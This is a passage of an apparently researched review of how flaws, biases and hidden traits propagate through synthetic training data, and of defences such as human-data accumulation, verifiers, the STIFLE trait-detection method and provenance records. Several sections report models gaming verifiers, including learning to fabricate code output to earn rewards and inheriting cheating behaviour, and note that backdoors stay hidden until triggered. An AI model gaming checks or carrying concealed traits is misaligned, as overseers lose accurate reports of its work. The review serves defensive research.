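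Visokay and colleagues corrected for detector errors. They treated pages flagged before 2022 as false alarms and used collections of known machine text to estimate how much their detectors missed. Their main detector, an open version of Pangram, caught about 72% of fully machine-written English texts but only 36% of those in other languages. They estimated the overall share at between 22.9% and 24.4%. That range may be too narrow, because much of the known machine text came from models from around 2023, and the non-English collection had no French, Spanish or Japanese.

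The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is surprising, since both teams used the same archive and the same open detector. Missed texts explain only a little of it. With a false alarm rate of 1%, which is roughly what the Pew study found on early pages, the corrected Pew figure would be

(0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01) = 0.13.

Visokay and colleagues also excluded captures without enough readable text, about 42% of the total. If the Pew sample had the same proportion of such pages and the detector flagged none of them, the figure for the rest would be about 22%. The remaining difference may come from how the teams extracted text and where they set the detector's threshold. Both teams report that the share is rising, and Visokay and colleagues put the increase at 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before.

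Even the higher estimates leave a lot of human text to dilute a flaw. Suppose a developer trained each new model on a fresh mixture with 24% machine text, all of it from the previous model. In the simple recurrence for a flaw's share, a flaw absent from human text would grow only if models repeated it more than about four times as often as it appeared in their training data. A bias that is already in human text, and that each model exaggerates by 20%, would settle about 7% above its human rate, or 25% above if half the mixture were machine text. Real training sets differ from the web because developers filter pages and give some sources more weight.

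The web shows some signs of the models' tendencies. In the sample of Dolezal and colleagues, machine-written or machine-assisted pages scored 0.70 for positive sentiment, compared with 0.34 for other pages, and they were more similar to each other in meaning. Months with more machine text also had more positive pages overall. Paid fact-checkers who checked claims from the pages did not find significantly more factual errors in those months. These correlations cover less than three years, so anything else that changed steadily in that time could have contributed. The study also did not test whether later models trained on this text produce more positive writing.

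### Bias in successive models

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (July 2026) that many biases increase with each new generation of models. They describe a loop in which biased answers influence people's decisions, and the results return to the next model through text and feedback.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite five studies for the increase. Two compare what models say about social groups with the associations they reveal indirectly. The others concern speakers of African American English, judgements of character from faces, and biases towards invented groups. They say the dialect study and one of the association studies indicate that hidden bias grows as models get larger, while alignment training reduces only open bias. Larger models could show more hidden bias even after a single round of training on human text. The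 biases towards invented groups arose while the models were making repeated choices, so the models can't simply have inherited them from earlier models.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite an experiment for only one part of the loop, the model's influence on people. In hiring tests, participants followed a moderately biased model's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite no study that follows those decisions into training data and then into a new model.

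Successive models also differ in ways other than their exposure to earlier models' output. A larger network may learn faint associations that a smaller one misses. Developers may add new sources of human text, or change the fine-tuning so that a model stops refusing certain questions. A newer model can also appear more biased because it understands more of the test questions. Suppose two models both favour the stereotyped option 70% of the time when they understand a question, and otherwise pick at random between two options. If the older model understands 40% of the questions and the newer one 95%, they will choose the stereotyped option 58% and 69% of the time, although their underlying bias is the same.

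Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers to keep old models available, disclose their data sources and give researchers copies saved at successive stages of training. Researchers could then run the same test on every version to find when a bias increased. If it increased before fine-tuning, reused answers in the fine-tuning data couldn't be the cause, though machine-written web pages still could.

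## Tests of ways to stop a flaw from spreading

A company can try to stop a flaw at several points: in the seed set, in the mix of training data, in the checks on new items, and in the trained model. Each measure catches only some kinds of flaw.

### Checking the seeds and principles by hand

At five minutes an item, one person could check 200 seed instructions and answers in about 17 hours. A batch of 20,000 synthetic items would take about 1,700 hours, and the work would start again with each round. An attentive reader with a reference book would probably find both the wrong temperature formula and the mistake in Self-Instruct's list of countries.

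Small, well-known data sets still contain errors that people have missed. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of mistakes in automatic checking. They report that 11% of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions were wrong. In a sample from another collection of questions paired with database queries, 62% of the items had annotation errors.

Reading items one at a time also misses flaws that look harmless. A skewed frequency shows up only when items are counted, and a trigger can be an ordinary phrase. Even a strict filter can miss a hidden trait. In one experiment in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, a teacher model told to love lions wrote lists of human names. A format and vocabulary filter passed 24,857 lists, in which Lionel and Leo were suspiciously common. A judge model then removed every list with even a faint reference to lions, which left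 5,590. Student models trained on those lists still came to prefer lions.

The C3AI experiments suggest that people can't tell what a model will learn from a principle just by reading it. A better check is to apply each principle to pairs of answers in which the right choice is known. For example, "Prefer the answer that sounds more certain" would fail when a confident wrong answer is paired with a hedged correct one. No published study seems to have repaired a seed set or a list of principles and then compared later models with and without the repair.

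### Keeping human data in the pool

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether models still get worse when their output is added to the earlier training data instead of replacing it. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of children's stories and had each model write an equally large collection for the next round. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models became steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the models stayed as good or improved. The larger pool doesn't fully explain this, because models trained on an equally large pool of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

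A linear model shows why. Each fit to new data adds some random error. If the company replaces the old data with new data, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so ten rounds add ten times as much as one. If it adds new data to the old, the newest batch is 1/i of the pool in round i, so it adds 1/i² as much. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's error. If the company instead regenerates the whole pool each round, with the pool growing at the same rate, round i adds 1/i as much, and the total reaches 2.9 times the first round's error after ten rounds and 5.2 times after 100.

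In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" children's stories, so accumulation also kept any faults those models had introduced. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model can be worse than one trained on human data alone, because the pool fills with synthetic text. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds no extra benefit from accumulation when each round's batch is larger than the last.

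Keeping all earlier batches can make a flaw in the seed data fade more slowly. Suppose 0.5% of the company's first batch contains the wrong temperature formula, each model repeats the mistake at the rate found in its training data, and a tenth of every new batch is human data without the mistake. After ten rounds, the flawed share is 0.17% if the company trains only on the newest batch and 0.41% if it keeps everything. If half of each new batch is human data, the share falls below 0.001% with only the newest batch and to 0.17% with everything kept. Correcting the seed data is therefore better than waiting for new data to dilute the flaw.

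Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove a general result for accumulation with fresh human data in every round. Let α be the human share of each round's new data, and suppose that a model trained on n clean examples has an error of at most a constant times n^−p. After t rounds, the distance from the true distribution is then at most a constant times

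t^−min(p, α),

with an extra logarithm when p = α. If α is 0.1 and p is larger, halving this limit takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

A constant bias in the human data remains, as in Turgeman and Tirer's bell-curve model. If the bias in new human data shrinks steadily, the models can converge to the truth even if they start out biased, a case that Taori and Hashimoto's theorem did not cover. But the proof of convergence assumes a training method that would recover any distribution in its class given enough data. A model that exaggerates common answers, for example because the developer lowers the temperature, doesn't meet that condition.

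Putting human text into the prompts is less effective than keeping human examples in the pool. Proskurina and colleagues measured a gender gap that grew even though every biography in their seeded runs began with human-written words.

### Checking output against an outside source

A verifier accepts or rejects each new item. It can be a program that runs code, a proof checker, an answer key or another model. A few lines of code could reject every wrong temperature conversion, whether the mistake came from a seed, from the model's earlier training or from chance.

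Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied models that retrain only on verified output. In their theory, the verifier has its own estimate of the truth and accepts data close enough to that estimate. They prove that, with growing batches, repeated retraining moves the model to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier speeds this up but doesn't change where the model ends up.

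Suppose the true value is 37, the first model's estimate is 40 and the verifier's is 36. If each round closes 30% of the gap between the model and the verifier, the model reaches 37.4 after three rounds, 37.0 after four and 36.1 after ten. A developer who stopped at round four would conclude that verification had worked perfectly. With more rounds, the model's estimate approaches 36, so the verifier's error replaces the error from the seed data.

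Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds. A verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the best tenth of the output for each digit. The generator's FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. Without a verifier, quality got much worse, and with verifiers trained on less data, it stopped improving early or declined. In a 15-round test on news summaries, selecting summaries by their similarity to human-written ones improved a small language model until its score levelled off.

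A verifier's reference data can also be too narrow. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study institutions that can't pool their records, such as hospitals, in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. If a hospital selects synthetic data by comparing it with its own patients, it discards rare cases it has never seen. The researchers proved that this kind of selection speeds up the loss of variety, and found that a shared reference built without exchanging raw records reduced the loss. A judge that used the company's 200 seeds as its standard could narrow the data in the same way.

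Some filters use no outside information. Lei and colleagues tested one that selects coding items by how hard the answer is to predict from the question. A model trained on the selected quarter of the items solved 72.0% of HumanEval's problems, slightly fewer than one trained on a random quarter.

### How accurate a verifier must be

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, a verifier marks each as right or wrong, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that if the verifier's mistakes are random, the direction of learning depends on

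J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

Wrong answers decline if J is above zero, show no systematic change if it is zero, and become dominant if it is below zero. In the theory, a small positive J slows learning but doesn't change the end point.

The same threshold applies when a company filters data and trains on what passes. Each round multiplies the odds of a flaw by the acceptance rate for flawed items divided by the rate for sound ones. A verifier that accepts 90% of right temperature answers and 30% of wrong ones cuts the flaw from 0.5% to 0.17% in one round. But if a judge model has learned the same wrong formula as the generator, and accepts 40% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, the flaw would reach 94% after ten rounds. The judge could be excellent on every other subject, in which case its average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

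Adding more judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models gave only about as much information as two independent ones. They also report that a rule-based checker tested on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. On the same problems, a language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. Proof checkers certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the person or model that wrote the statement may have misunderstood the problem.

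Experiments with random errors are fairly reassuring. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to the rewards used to train an eight-billion-parameter model to program. At error rates up to 20%, the average score stayed within about one percentage point of the score with correct rewards. They don't claim a general threshold. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left a model worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

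A verifier that shares the model's errors does more harm. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested answer keys that contained a model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. Rechecking the answers was the only remedy that worked.

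Verifier errors are most dangerous when a model can learn to exploit them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", progress stalled early. When it was "python", the models learned to write code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. At first, the verifier had accepted very few wrong answers. The damage was greater for words that the model already used often, so a verbal habit from the seed data could make a verifier's weakness easier to exploit.

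In another study in the review, researchers trained six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated the verifier. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Filtering out solutions that weren't truly correct removed the inherited cheating.

Other accepted errors don't grow. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained some small coding models with a common set of about three tests per task, and others with about 105 harder tests. Many wrong programs passed the easy tests, and nearly half of the accepted failures in the main experiment were genuine bugs. Yet after 400 steps, the two groups differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new problems, and the share of wrong programs that earned rewards hadn't risen. The models already made the same mistakes before training. Zhang also predicted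 which tasks would reward errors (correlation 0.80) by sampling 16 programs per task before training and running both sets of tests on them.

### Looking for an unknown trait

A verifier would accept a correct sum or a valid list of numbers even if the teacher model that wrote it loves owls. Most defences against such hidden traits, like the bias score of Cho and colleagues, require the developer to guess the trait first. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes STIFLE, a method that works without this guess.

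The developer has one teacher write several data sets on different tasks, trains a separate copy of the same original model on each, and records how the weights change. A hidden trait should add nearly the same change every time, while useful skills add changes that vary with the task. STIFLE estimates the direction of the trait as

S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1,

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S is a matrix that describes how the changes vary across data sets. If the components vary independently, this amounts to dividing each one's average by its variance.

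Suppose three data sets change the weights by 0.95, 1.1 and 0.95 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. Dividing each average by its variance (0.005 for the trait and 10.7 for the skill) gives 200 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate now points almost entirely in the direction of the trait.

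The developer can subtract this component from a model's weight change to weaken the trait. Subtracting several times the full amount can reveal what the trait is. In the tests, subtracting five to eight times the full amount made models mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA to test nine animal preferences across ten tasks, including number lists, code, summaries and names of minerals. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine tasks and removed it from the model trained on that task. They report that some strength of removal eliminated the preference in every task without harming performance, though they didn't measure performance on code. They present the results as curves and give no overall success rate. To find the right strength, a developer must first identify the trait and then test for it.

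STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone has to inspect the result. It can also fail if a trait affects some data sets much more than others, or if the tasks depend on the trait. The researchers argue that an unevenly transferred trait is less of a threat because students won't acquire it reliably. That argument doesn't hold for a backdoor, which is dangerous because it stays hidden until the trigger appears. The researchers didn't test a backdoor. STIFLE would probably also miss the wrong temperature formula if only one data set contained temperature questions.

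### Recording which model wrote what

Xie and Hu list watermarks among the proposed ways to find and remove synthetic data. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. In one common design, a secret key marks half of the possible tokens at each step, and the model slightly favours the marked half. A 200-token text without the watermark should contain about 100 marked tokens, give or take 7, so a text with 140 almost certainly came from the watermarked model. Paraphrasing can weaken the pattern, and text from models without a watermark doesn't have it.

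A provenance record is more useful for data that a company generates itself. The record can list the model, seeds, principle and round behind each item. If someone finds the wrong formula in a seed, the company can find every item generated from a prompt that contained that seed. The record could also show when a teacher and student share an original model. Sharing one makes subliminal learning more likely.

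Neither watermarks nor records show whether an item is correct. Developers also do not always need to separate human from synthetic text to prevent collapse, since Turgeman and Tirer's result for bell curves holds when training treats both the same way. No published experiment seems to have tested whether watermarks or records reduce the spread of a seed flaw.

### Costs and untested combinations

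The company pays for a seed check once, but for fresh human data in every round. Banerjee and colleagues give a price of $1.30 for a human comparison. At that price, 2,000 items a round would cost $2,600, and complete instructions with answers would probably cost more. Verification can take little time or money. In Gupta and Joshi's review, a small model that rechecked answers rejected by a rule added 6% to the time per training step, while a hybrid of rules and a model added 25.7% to training time. One automated process repaired nine of 11 faulty programming tasks for $3.60. STIFLE needs an extra training run for every data set, which meant nine runs for each estimate in the published tests. Provenance records cost little to keep from the start but may be impossible to reconstruct later.

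Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested nearly every remedy for verifier errors against only one kind of error. Yi and colleagues ran experiments for up to 60 rounds, but they measured overall quality and didn't track a planted flaw. STIFLE's tests covered one round. Other experiments tried restarting, quality filters and reward-based sampling. No study seems to have combined these with a corrected seed set, an outside verifier and a search for hidden traits over several rounds.

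Some of the measures may also interfere with each other. After ten rounds of accumulation, the company's pool would contain text from ten models, whereas STIFLE assumes that one teacher generated all the data sets. The company could use a provenance record to divide the pool by model, but nobody has tested whether STIFLE can find a trait that each of those models inherited from the one before.
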